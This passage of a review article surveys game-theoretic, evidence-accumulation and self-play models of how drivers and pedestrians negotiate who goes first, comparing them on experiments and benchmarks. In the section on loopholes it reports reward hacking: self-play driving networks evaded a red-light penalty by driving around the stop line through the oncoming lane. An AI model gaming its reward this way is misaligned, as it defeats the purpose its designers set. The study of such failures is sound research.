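| Non-accommodating level-0 | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Level-1, responding to the two new rules | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Earlier quantal level-k model (λ = 0.5) | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Equilibrium, or any action that is safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, or a similar path for the same manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |

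The accommodating rule matched more games than any model in which drivers reason about each other. Sarkar and colleagues find this unsurprising, because turning drivers generally give way to oncoming traffic. Much of the match may therefore come from drivers following the rules of the road, which they can do without working out what anyone else wants.

Together, the two new rules matched every game, but this is less impressive because the researchers could pick the rule after seeing what the driver did. The model does not predict when a driver will follow each rule, and Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it partly descriptive rather than predictive.

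The best equilibrium model has a similar weakness. It matched up to 90% of games, but only with average safety thresholds between −0.84 and −0.94, which are so low that a driver would accept almost any action. Sarkar and colleagues consider the level-1 model more reasonable because it needed less extreme thresholds. The test of the earlier quantal model was stricter, counting a match only if the model gave the observed action a probability of at least 50%.

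Sarkar and colleagues also used the models to drive simulated cars in three situations that often lead to crashes. Crashes occurred only when a car in the wrong lane tried to merge into a turning lane just before an intersection. The level-1 model crashed in 5.2% of these runs, the quantal model in 2.6%, and the two equilibrium models in 2.2% and 0.7%. A planner designed to allow for several kinds of driver at once crashed in 5.3%. The equilibrium models had an unrealistic advantage because their drivers knew each other's safety thresholds. The quantal model avoided crashes partly by driving more conservatively, and it completed the intended manoeuvres less often than the level-1 model.

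### Two drivers in linked simulators

Traffic recordings show who went first, but researchers cannot choose where the cars start. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had 18 people drive in a simulated merge in pairs. Each pair saw two lanes from above, joining at a single point, and each person controlled one car with an accelerator and a brake. Neither car had the right of way. The researchers asked participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and made them wait 20 seconds after a crash.

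The researchers used 11 combinations of starting positions and speeds, all of which would end in a crash if neither driver reacted. Each pair of drivers went through each combination ten times, and only 28 of the 990 encounters ended in a crash.

In five of the 11 combinations, the same car went first every time, whoever was driving. In four others, one car went first in a large majority of encounters. The outcome was close to even only when neither car had an advantage. The fitted formula gives a driver who would arrive 4 metres ahead (less than a car's length) at the same speed about a 99% chance of going first.

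Arrival order alone does not explain which car goes first. When two cars would reach the merge point together but one was faster, the slower one usually went first. It had started closer to the merge point and was visibly ahead for most of the approach, which made letting it go first a natural focal point. Drivers' personalities may therefore matter less than recordings suggest. A driver whom a researcher labels "courteous" for letting someone in may simply have been behind. The same problem could affect the social value orientations that Schwarting and colleagues estimated from motorway merges.

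Drivers also held one level of acceleration or braking for a while, then switched abruptly to another, so their speed plotted against time formed triangles. Many driving models predict smooth curves instead, because they penalise the square of the difference from a desired speed. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. They advise caution in predicting drivers with game-theoretic models that assume people are always optimising, even if those models allow for noisy choices.

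The finding does not rule out that drivers solve a game only occasionally. In most encounters without a crash, one driver sped up and the other slowed as soon as they gained control. Two drivers who expect the same equilibrium would do this. But each pair met 110 times and could learn each other's habits, which strangers on a slip road can't do. Participants also saw the road from above, which made speeds easier to judge than from a driver's seat, and they did not have to steer.

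### Pedestrians playing chicken

Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues have spent several years testing a game called *sequential chicken*, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same spot. On every turn, each chooses to move one square (slowing down) or two. A computer works out the equilibrium backwards from the crossing point, as Fisac and colleagues did for their strategic game. At first, each player has a small chance of slowing down on any turn, and this chance rises towards one half as they get closer. If only one slows down, the other goes first.

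Payoffs in the model are in seconds, so the penalty for a crash is the delay a person would accept to avoid one. Researchers can estimate this penalty from how late people yield. In the merge game, a driver who goes half the time behaves as if the crash penalty were 5, while one who goes 4% of the time behaves as if it were 100.

The early experiments used a board game, then had people walk towards each other. Camara and Fox (2020) report that 11% of participants in one of these experiments departed from the optimal strategy. Participants also cared more about saving time than about avoiding a collision, which Camara and Fox attribute to the safety of the experiment. Participants may have behaved this way because they were trying to win a game.

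Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, therefore moved the encounter into virtual reality. Participants wearing headsets walked across a space of about 6 by 3 metres while a virtual car, following the sequential chicken model, approached from 40 metres away. They crossed more cautiously than people in the earlier experiments, which suggests that the low crash costs found there came at least partly from the artificial setting.

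Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a small real car with a safety operator on board. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to step on every floor tile so that they walked slowly too. The 27 participants made 20 crossings each, and 572 of the recorded moments involved a conflict between the two paths. Yielding fitted the model closely. When the car had not yielded, almost no participants had yielded 4 metres from the meeting point, but almost all had by the time they reached it.

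The best-fitting crash penalty was only 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were also avoiding a smaller penalty, the discomfort of a vehicle entering their personal space. A simpler explanation is that no one expected to be hit, because the operator could stop the car at any moment. The participants involved in the three emergency stops said they had been testing the operator.

Soni and Fox's method of estimating the crash cost also has a weakness. The model assumes that both players have the same crash cost and know it, but the car used a cost of 100 seconds. If participants noticed how cautious the car was, their best response was to push ahead, and the model would make them appear indifferent to crashing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that yielding increases with closeness than of the value people put on a collision.

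### Why people hesitate

A matrix game predicts who goes first but not how long people take to decide. Psychologists often explain such delays by *evidence accumulation*. In these models, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for an action and acts when it reaches a threshold. A simple version updates the total E at each time step Δt by

E_new = (1 − Δt/T) · E_old + (Δt/T) · V,

where V is the current advantage of acting over doing nothing, and T sets how slowly the total changes. With T = 0.5 seconds and a threshold of 0.5, an advantage of 1 leads to action after about 0.35 seconds, and an advantage of 0.6 after about 0.9 seconds. An advantage of 0.4 never does.

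In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) applied a more general model of this kind to drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. Drivers were more likely to turn when the gap was larger. They took longer to decide when the oncoming car was more seconds away, but not when it was more metres away. The simple version above predicts faster decisions for larger gaps. One likely reason for the difference is that a driver with more time can wait for more evidence.

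Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combined evidence accumulation with game theory in a model of drivers and pedestrians. Instead of fitting one set of recordings, they looked for the simplest model that could reproduce five known habits:

- Drivers speed up to deny a pedestrian priority.
- Drivers brake harder than necessary and stop short, to show that the pedestrian can cross.
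- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians also slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

A model whose road users looked only half a second ahead reproduced just two of the five behaviors, slowing down before a yielding car and starting before it had stopped. Adding beliefs about the other person's intentions was not enough to explain why drivers stop short. The model reproduced stopping short only when the driver also considered the longer-term results of each action for both people. Braking harder than necessary was then worthwhile because it would make the pedestrian more likely to cross and shorten the driver's wait.

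The hesitation in front of a car that is not yielding came from errors in perception. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3 seconds to cross and estimates that the car is 4 seconds away, with a standard error of 1 second. There is still a 16% chance that the car is less than 3 seconds away. With the merge game's payoffs of 2 for going first and −100 for a crash, crossing is worth about −14 on average. The pedestrian is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the time available, but only overestimating it is dangerous, so the pedestrian slows down. When Markkula and colleagues instead added random noise directly to the values of actions, simulated pedestrians were as likely to speed up as to slow down. This is a problem for models such as quantal response, which represent all human limits as noise in the final choice.

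Markkula and colleagues then tested the model without fitting it to the new data. In a virtual-reality laboratory, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing in front of approaching cars. When the car was yielding, many people crossed either early or only when it had almost stopped. The models predicted this pattern only if they included both evidence accumulation and a process for combining successive uncertain observations. In another experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian a total of 1,280 times in linked simulators. The model predicted well how the outcome changed with the cars' timing and with whether there was a zebra crossing.

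These results strongly support adding perception and timing to game models, but not abandoning game theory. The model still contains payoffs, and its road users expect others to favour actions that benefit themselves. The model's drivers speed up less than people do to deny a pedestrian priority, and some versions got stuck at a standstill. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of mechanisms might explain the same data equally well.

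### Risk thresholds instead of payoffs

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, went further and left out the other driver's payoffs. Each simulated driver does the following:

1. The driver plans a comfortable path at the preferred speed.
2. The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and forms a range of expectations about where it will be.
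3. The driver estimates the risk that the two cars will overlap.
4. If the risk exceeds an upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If it stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

The driver behind has more responsibility for avoiding a crash, so the risk thresholds also depend on the cars' positions. Because plans change only when the risk crosses a threshold, the model produces the same triangular speed patterns as human drivers.

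Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the 18 drivers from their merging experiment and simulated all 990 encounters. The simulated drivers crashed 29 times and the human drivers 28 times, with average gaps of 4.8 and 4.5 metres. The model also captured differences between the two drivers in a pair. In one pair, the left driver made most of the adjustments and had a fitted upper threshold of 0.49, compared with 0.63 for the other driver. But some simulated drivers stopped completely after a misunderstanding, which no human driver did.

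The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same people whose behavior the model matched, and they chose ten other settings by hand, so the close match does not show how well the model predicts new drivers. They also did not compare it with a game model on the same encounters. The results show that a model can reproduce simple merges without equilibrium reasoning, but not that it does so better than a game model would.

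The driver who stops short for a pedestrian is harder to explain this way, because the drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' model react to another person's movement but do not choose their own movements to influence that person. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, which sets out the framework behind the model, argues that understanding traffic requires going beyond game theory and one-way influence. Markkula and colleagues' results support this only in part, because their model needed more than a simple game but also needed drivers who anticipate how others will respond.

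### Limits of the evidence

Most tests of game models depend on payoffs that the researchers chose. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the three weights in their payoffs by hand and suggest learning them from data in future work. A driver who cares more about time than the weights imply will seem to make mistakes, even when making the best choices by their own preferences. Learning the payoffs from the same recordings used for the test creates a different problem. Inverse methods assume a rule for how drivers choose, and the fitted payoffs can hide cases where drivers don't follow it.

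Recordings also contain very few near-crashes, although almost every prediction depends on the penalty assigned to a crash. Suppose all 1,678 games from Waterloo and Germany had been exact ties. With a crash penalty of 10,000, a driver playing the merge game's mixed equilibrium would have gone less than once on average across all of them. With a penalty of a million, the driver would practically never have gone, so the data could hardly distinguish the two penalties. The Waterloo recordings contained only one case of the wrong-lane merge that caused crashes in Sarkar and colleagues' simulations. Simulators can produce as many conflicts as researchers want, but their participants can't be hurt.

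Researchers often score a model by the average distance between predicted and actual paths, which can hide these problems. Most driving is routine, so a model can score well while wrongly predicting the few seconds in which two people settle who goes first. Markkula and colleagues warn that training a model to reduce this distance does not guarantee human-like interaction. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators typically replay recorded paths, as NAVSIM does, or move the other cars by simple rules, so simulated traffic is often no better as a test.

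It is also unclear how well the results apply to other places and people. Sarkar and Czarnecki's ranking of 25 models comes from one Canadian intersection at midday. The drivers in the merging experiment were 25 years old on average, and the 60 pedestrians in Markkula and colleagues' first experiment were between 19 and 36. Testing the same models in several places helps. Sarkar and colleagues did this with the German recordings, but their smallest German sample had only 77 games.

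## Can driving strategies be learned instead of computed?

Solvers that compute an equilibrium while the car is driving need every player's payoffs as input, and most slow down sharply with each extra car. The alternative is to train a neural network in advance, in an enormous number of simulated encounters, until it drives well. On the road, the car then only has to feed the current situation into the network and carry out the action it returns.

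### Driving as a Markov game

The mathematical setting for this kind of learning is a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It has:

- players, numbered 1 to N
- situations, or states, written s
- actions for each player, with aᵢ for the action of player i
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), which gives the probability that the next state is s′
- a reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) for each player, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

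A strategy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Player i tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted sum of its own rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A Markov game is the dynamic game that the equilibrium solvers solve, with chance added. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. The merge game is a Markov game with one state and one step. A Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one Nash equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the present state.

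Real drivers do not know the whole state, so *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) treats traffic as a partially observed game. Each car observes only the lanes and vehicles within 50 metres, written oᵢ, and chooses its action from its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ).

### Self-play step by step

*Self-play* trains a strategy by letting copies of it interact with each other in simulation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, also count play against past versions of the strategy. Level-k drivers learn among traffic that stays fixed at the level below, whereas in self-play the traffic improves as fast as the learner does. Most systems for driving use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works as follows:

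1. The simulator fills many road scenes with cars, and one neural network controls all of them. It receives each car's own observation and destination, so the cars behave differently although they share the network.
2. Every car acts, the simulator moves them all, and each car receives its own reward. There is no team score.
3. The computer works out whether each action turned out better than expected. A separate network, the critic, estimates V(o), the future reward to expect from observation o. The simplest measure is the *advantage*, A = r + γV(o′) − V(o), where o′ is the next observation.
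4. The computer pools the experience of all the cars. It changes the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO keeps each change small. With the setting in *TerraTransfer* (2026), raising an action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value earns no further credit.
5. The updated network takes over every car, and the cycle repeats.

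A scene with 100 cars therefore supplies 100 drivers' worth of experience at once, and the training needs no recordings of people.

### What theory guarantees

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In two-player games of this kind, suitable forms of self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, at least on average over training. It does not matter which equilibrium they find, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent.

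Neither result holds for traffic, where players share some interests and not others. Self-play may cycle forever, as iterated best response does in the slipstream example. It may also settle on an equilibrium that works only among copies of the same learned policy.

In the merge game, for example, suppose that the shared network cannot distinguish the two cars and makes each go with probability p. Training raises p when it is below the mixed-equilibrium value of 4/103, where going has the higher expected payoff, and lowers p when it is above. The network settles on that equilibrium, in which both cars usually yield and their combined payoff is the lowest of the three equilibria.

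If the observation includes which road the car is on, the network can learn either that the main road goes first or that the slip road does. Both conventions are equilibria with an average payoff of 0.5 per car, and chance events early in training decide which one emerges. If one company's network learns "main road first" and another's learns "slip road first", each coordinates perfectly with its own copies. But when the first company's car is on the main road and the second's is on the slip road, both go and crash. When they swap roads, both yield. Averaged over these two cases, the payoff is −51 per car.

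Human drivers are also strangers to a car trained by self-play, because they don't share the private conventions it learned in training. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call such conventions "alien" in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

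### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play for driving at a far larger scale than earlier experiments. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 scenes at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The roads come from eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the program skips samples whose advantage is close to zero, which make up as much as 80% of the total.

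The cars earn rewards for reaching their destinations and staying centred in their lanes. They lose reward for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh movements. Each simulated road user has its own random weights on these terms, and the network receives the weights of the car it is controlling, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively. Some of the drivers it controls tend to run red lights, and a rare few are willing to drive against the traffic. No car knows another's weights or destination, so each must deal with drivers of unknown type, as in a Bayesian game. This variety probably also discourages private conventions, because those that rely on considerate drivers fail when some drivers are inconsiderate.

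The cars learned to interact in several ways that no reward term describes. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway. After 100 million transitions (a transition is one car moving one step), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all of them got through without incident. The cars also took turns merging, resolved gridlocks and made multi-point turns to get around obstructions. Their choices depended on what others did. A car turned left if the oncoming driver yielded and otherwise waited, and it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater.

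Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded drives and has the surrounding cars react according to simple rules, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong hand-designed planner. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged that five were both avoidable and the network's fault. In most of the others, a car controlled by simple rules drove into the network's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

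In simulation, the network averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with the 829,000 kilometres that American drivers average between police-reported crashes. But the simulated traffic consisted entirely of copies of the network, with weights that put safety first. The result is good evidence that the copies drive safely with one another, but little evidence of how safely they would drive among other road users.

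### Loopholes and missing rules

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar networks on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to put one in a real car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 simulated years of driving. On the standard test routes of CARLA, another driving simulator, the networks scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The smaller scale may explain much of the gap, but specific features of the rewards caused some of the failures.

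The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This is *reward hacking*, earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Most of the other violations occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red, whereas the training did not. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its reward appears to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues do not know why.

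An equilibrium solver with the same payoffs and a long enough horizon could find the same loophole, because the fault is in the payoffs. Self-play is especially likely to find such loopholes because it tries so many manoeuvres.

The networks also had no reward for stopping at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers left the penalty out. They watched 117 stop-sign violations:

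- In 62%, there was no one the car needed to yield to.
- In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The clearest case of a private convention came from 63 scenarios in which two cars, each controlled by a copy of the network, approached the same junction, one on the main road and the other behind a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59% of the scenarios. Hiding the line from the network changed which car went first in only one scenario, so the copies reliably avoided collisions with a convention that had almost nothing to do with the line. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

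The car did learn other rules. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenarios, although before left turns it often changed lanes only in the last three seconds. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the car let them go first 85% of the time, usually by passing behind them, but it stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

These results fit the theory. A car loses reward if it hits a pedestrian, so the rewards favour avoiding pedestrians even without a rule. A priority sign only selects one of two safe orders of passing, and the rewards don't favour the legal one.

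The varied weights worked as intended. In this simulator, the penalty for a collision at speed v is C(1 + 0.1v), where C is the car's own collision weight, and the reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25. At 10 metres per second, a car with C = 0.05 receives a penalty of only 0.1 for a crash, which is less than the reward for one waypoint. Pairs in which at least one car had a weight below 0.1 made up about 19% of all pairs but 49% of collisions.

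### Keeping self-play close to human driving

One remedy is to add a reward term for every missing rule, but some rules are hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way to determine whether a car had yielded at a stop line. The other remedy is to use recordings of human driving as an anchor. The computer first trains a network τ to imitate people, then penalises the self-play network π for departing from it. The training loss becomes

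L = L_PPO + λ · D(τ‖π), with D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a | o) · ln(τ(a | o) / π(a | o)).

The sum runs over the actions a, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two networks give each action the same probability, and grows as their probabilities move apart.

Suppose people on the main road go 90% of the time in the merge game. A network that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.14, and one that goes 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.8. Both conventions earn the same reward in self-play, so even a small λ can tip the network towards the human one early in training, before it has settled on either.

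Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied this method, *data-regularised self-play*, to driving in 2024. Their simulator ran at 2,000 steps per second, so five days of training covered only 140 million transitions.

SPACeR (2025) uses a much larger anchor, a model trained on Waymo's recordings to predict the next movement of every vehicle in a scene. The anchor receives the whole scene, while the self-play network receives only what is near its own car. Chang and colleagues add to each car's reward the logarithm of the probability that the anchor gives to the car's action. They also penalise the divergence D(π‖τ), which runs in the opposite direction from the one used in the 2024 version. The 2024 penalty mainly discourages a network from neglecting things that people do, while SPACeR's mainly discourages it from doing things that people hardly ever do.

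*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists results for simulated vehicles on the same test. The realism score, from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, measures how likely the recorded human driving is, based on 32 simulations of each scene.

| Method | Realism | Collisions | Distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with task rewards only | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m |
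| Data-regularised self-play (2024) | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR (2025) | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m |
| Imitation of recordings (CAT-K) | 0.766 | 6.0% | 1.5 m |

The 2024 method made little difference in this comparison, while SPACeR kept much closer to the recorded paths without colliding more often. The imitation model was the most realistic but collided most. Since it learned from recordings, it had less practice recovering from situations human drivers rarely get into. SPACeR's network is also about ten times faster, which matters for simulating traffic. However, the SPACeR researchers also produced the figures for the rival methods.

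In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues studied how much human data the anchor needs. They gave their cars a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and trained them on 20 billion transitions, about 63 years of driving. They then put one car controlled by the network in traffic replayed from recordings of people.

| Training | Collisions that were the car's fault | Car left the road |
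|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes of human data | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation only, 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, though the cars left the road more than twice as often. The collisions were also milder, with 2.0% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the data. Cars trained with the data took 64 steps on average to reach their destinations instead of 38, because they no longer rushed. Their realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 and did not improve with more data, while imitation learning scored 0.755.

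The replayed cars follow their recorded paths no matter what the network does, so this test shows whether the network's driving is compatible with human driving, but not whether people would respond to it as predicted. In the 200 most difficult scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

### Cameras, generated scenes and mixed traffic

Most self-play networks receive a tidy list of positions and speeds, which a real car has to extract from its sensors. Training from realistic camera images would be far too slow. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, avoid this with a simplified picture of the world, in which vehicles are plain boxes and lane markings thin strips. They proceed in stages:

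1. A small "teacher" network learns by self-play from exact positions and speeds.
2. A large "student" network drives every car using the simplified pictures. At each situation it reaches, the computer calculates what the teacher would do, and trains the student to do the same.
3. The researchers retrain only the part of the student that interprets images, so that real photographs produce the same internal signals as the simplified pictures.

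On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student scored 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best version of the same design that learned from human paths. The student did worse on the most extreme scenes (21.6 against 25.8). *TerraTransfer* also trains a camera-based driver from a self-play teacher without human demonstrations.

Researchers can also generate varied training scenes. Wu and colleagues take only the road maps from recordings and fill them with random traffic, including construction zones, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross mid-block. The network trains by self-play, but rule-following vehicles drive among its copies, so it cannot rely on every other vehicle sharing its habits. It used no human demonstrations, yet its simulated vehicles were almost as realistic as SPACeR's (0.740) and collided in only 0.6% of cases. As a planner, it scored 94.2 on nuPlan, just above Gigaflow.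 On InterPlan, which alters recorded scenes to make them rare and difficult, it scored 70.9, against 63.7 for the best earlier planner. But several of InterPlan's categories, such as construction zones and accident sites, closely resemble the scenes it was trained on.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for highways. A network trained on generated traffic on 22 American highway maps substantially outperformed an earlier self-play method on 512 recorded scenes that were not used in its training.

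Pedestrians and cyclists can learn alongside the cars. In Chang, Wu and colleagues' *SHRED* (2026), each kind of road user has its own way of moving and its own rewards, and a car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. Training all three together raised the InterPlan score to 67.5, from 54.2 for a version that trained only the cars and scripted the pedestrians. This suggests that learning among reactive pedestrians helps, but it isn't necessary for a good score, since TerraZero's planner scored higher while controlling only vehicles. In crowded scenes, the simulated pedestrians also began to walk in groups, although each was rewarded only for its own progress and safety.

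### How much of this has reached real roads?

Far less evidence comes from real roads than from simulators. Gigaflow's results come entirely from simulation. The SHRED researchers did not test transfer to real driving, and Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real driving.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) explains why moving from simulation to real driving is difficult. A network may depend on inputs that only the simulator supplies, and its actions are tuned to the simulator's model of how a car moves. Even moving from one simulator to another can fail. Sisask and colleagues' networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration.

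The carmaker Xiaomi uses self-play for real-world deployment, according to its technical report, *DriveZero* (2026). Xiaomi chose it because simulated cars that follow rules or replay recorded driving do not respond as real drivers do. On nuPlan, whose cars follow simple rules, self-play made little difference. Xiaomi's choice of training method is not evidence of how safely its cars drive, and establishing a crash rate takes a very large number of kilometres.

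PlusAI (2026), which develops automated trucks, also trains its network with self-play. The network generates several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck takes one. This is the company's description of its own product, not a test result.

### Predictors that answer each other in rounds

Networks can also learn the structure of a game from recordings, without self-play. GameFormer, which Zhiyu Huang, Haochen Liu and Chen Lv published in 2023, predicts the paths of all nearby road users together and plans the automated car's path in the same calculation. Following the idea of level-k reasoning, it gives each road user an initial path in the first round. In every later round, it revises each path in response to those predicted for everyone else in the previous round. Training compares the results with recorded driving.

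If each round were an exact best response, this would be iterated best response with everyone updating at once. That method converges to the Nash equilibrium in the gap-sharing game, but in the merge game it can leave both cars switching forever between going and yielding. A network trained on recordings can avoid this switching because the recordings show which car went first, and the network can learn the cues that decided it. The rounds are therefore better understood as refining a joint forecast than as moving towards an equilibrium.

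GameFormer handled unusual scenes poorly despite its game structure. Wu and colleagues report that it scored 11 on InterPlan, while a simple rule for following the car ahead scored 31. DTPP, a 2024 planner by some of GameFormer's developers, forecasts how others would respond to each branch of its own plan, and it scored 25. ReWAM, a 2026 system that also works in rounds, improved little after the second round. GameFormer's low score probably has more to do with its training data than with the rounds, since recordings contain few construction zones or accident sites.

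### Learned and computed strategies compared

Learned strategies clearly need less computation while driving. ALGAMES, one of the faster equilibrium solvers, took 860 milliseconds to solve a four-car ramp merge. Gigaflow's network makes 7.4 million decisions per second on eight graphics processors when it handles many cars at once. A learned strategy also needs no search that might fail to converge. Developers do the heavy computation once, in training, but must repeat it if they change the rewards in a way the training did not cover.

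Computed strategies are easier to inspect than learned ones. A solver returns a predicted path for every player and the payoffs that make those paths best responses, so an engineer can see which assumption was wrong, whereas a network returns only an action. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined their network by removing one vehicle at a time from a scene and measuring how much the chosen action changed. This shows which vehicles mattered, but not how the network predicted they would move. Sisask and colleagues discovered the traffic-light loophole only by watching recordings of violations.

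The two approaches can also work together. *DriveZero* draws several actions from its network, simulates each a few steps ahead, and replaces the network's first choice only if another scores better by a fixed margin. This raised its average nuPlan score from 93.0 to 93.6.

Behaviour with unfamiliar partners is the hardest to compare. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners in 1,000 highly interactive scenes, varied who drove the other cars, and scored each planner out of 100. The rule-based planner assumes that other cars keep their speed and picks the best of 15 candidate paths, without solving a game. The hybrid uses the same rules but hands control to the self-play network when every candidate fails.

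| Who drives the other cars | Rule-based planner | Self-play network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of self-play network | 29.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| A rule for following the car ahead | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| A model that imitates people | 30.4 | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| Replayed recordings of people | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that networks trained purely by self-play adapt too closely to their training partners. The table only partly supports this. The self-play network's score fell by 38% when replayed human drivers replaced self-play partners, but the score of the rule-based planner, which was not trained with any partners, also fell by 29%. Some of the drop therefore comes from replayed human drivers being harder to drive among. The self-play network still beat the rule-based planner with every kind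 of partner.

A computed strategy can also fail with strangers if it assumes the wrong payoffs or the wrong equilibrium. But a planner can compute several equilibria and use the other driver's movements to infer which one they are following. Gigaflow's network has no memory and receives only current positions and speeds, so it cannot gather evidence about a driver over several seconds. SHRED's network has a memory. In CARLA, Sisask and colleagues' car sometimes pulled out to pass the vehicle in front and met an oncoming car, and both braked in time but then neither moved.

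## How cautious should a car be when its prediction may be wrong?

A plan that relies on someone else's cooperation is safe only while the car can still abandon it. Sisask and colleagues' overtaking car could still brake, but Kataria and colleagues' two leaders collided. In the merge game, a car that goes because it is 97% sure the other driver will cooperate receives a payoff of −100 in the other 3% of encounters, unless it can stop. The car's designers therefore have to decide how much bad behavior by other people the plan must withstand.

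### Treating the other driver as an adversary

The most cautious planner treats the encounter as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as if the other driver wanted a crash. It then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the merge game, the worst outcome of going is −100 and the worst outcome of yielding is −2, so the car always yields.

For cars in motion, *reachability analysis* finds every situation from which the car can avoid a crash whatever the other driver does. The computer works backwards:

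1. It marks as lost every situation in which the cars overlap.
2. It steps back a fraction of a second. It marks a situation as lost if, for every action the car could take, the other driver has a reply that leads to a lost situation.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more lost situations.

In symbols, if d(x) is the distance between the cars in situation x, the computer solves

V(x) = min{ d(x), max_a min_b V(f(x, a, b)) },

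where a is the car's action, b is the other driver's action and f gives the next situation. V(x) is the smallest distance that the car can guarantee from then on, so the car is safe if V(x) is above zero.

Suppose a car that can brake at 4 metres per second squared follows one that can brake at 8, and both travel at 20 metres per second. The follower needs 50 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 25. Any gap under 25 metres is therefore unsafe, because the follower would have to leave its lane to avoid a crash if the car ahead braked fully. A planner can use this result as a filter that allows any action in safe situations and brakes only when the car is about to enter an unsafe one.

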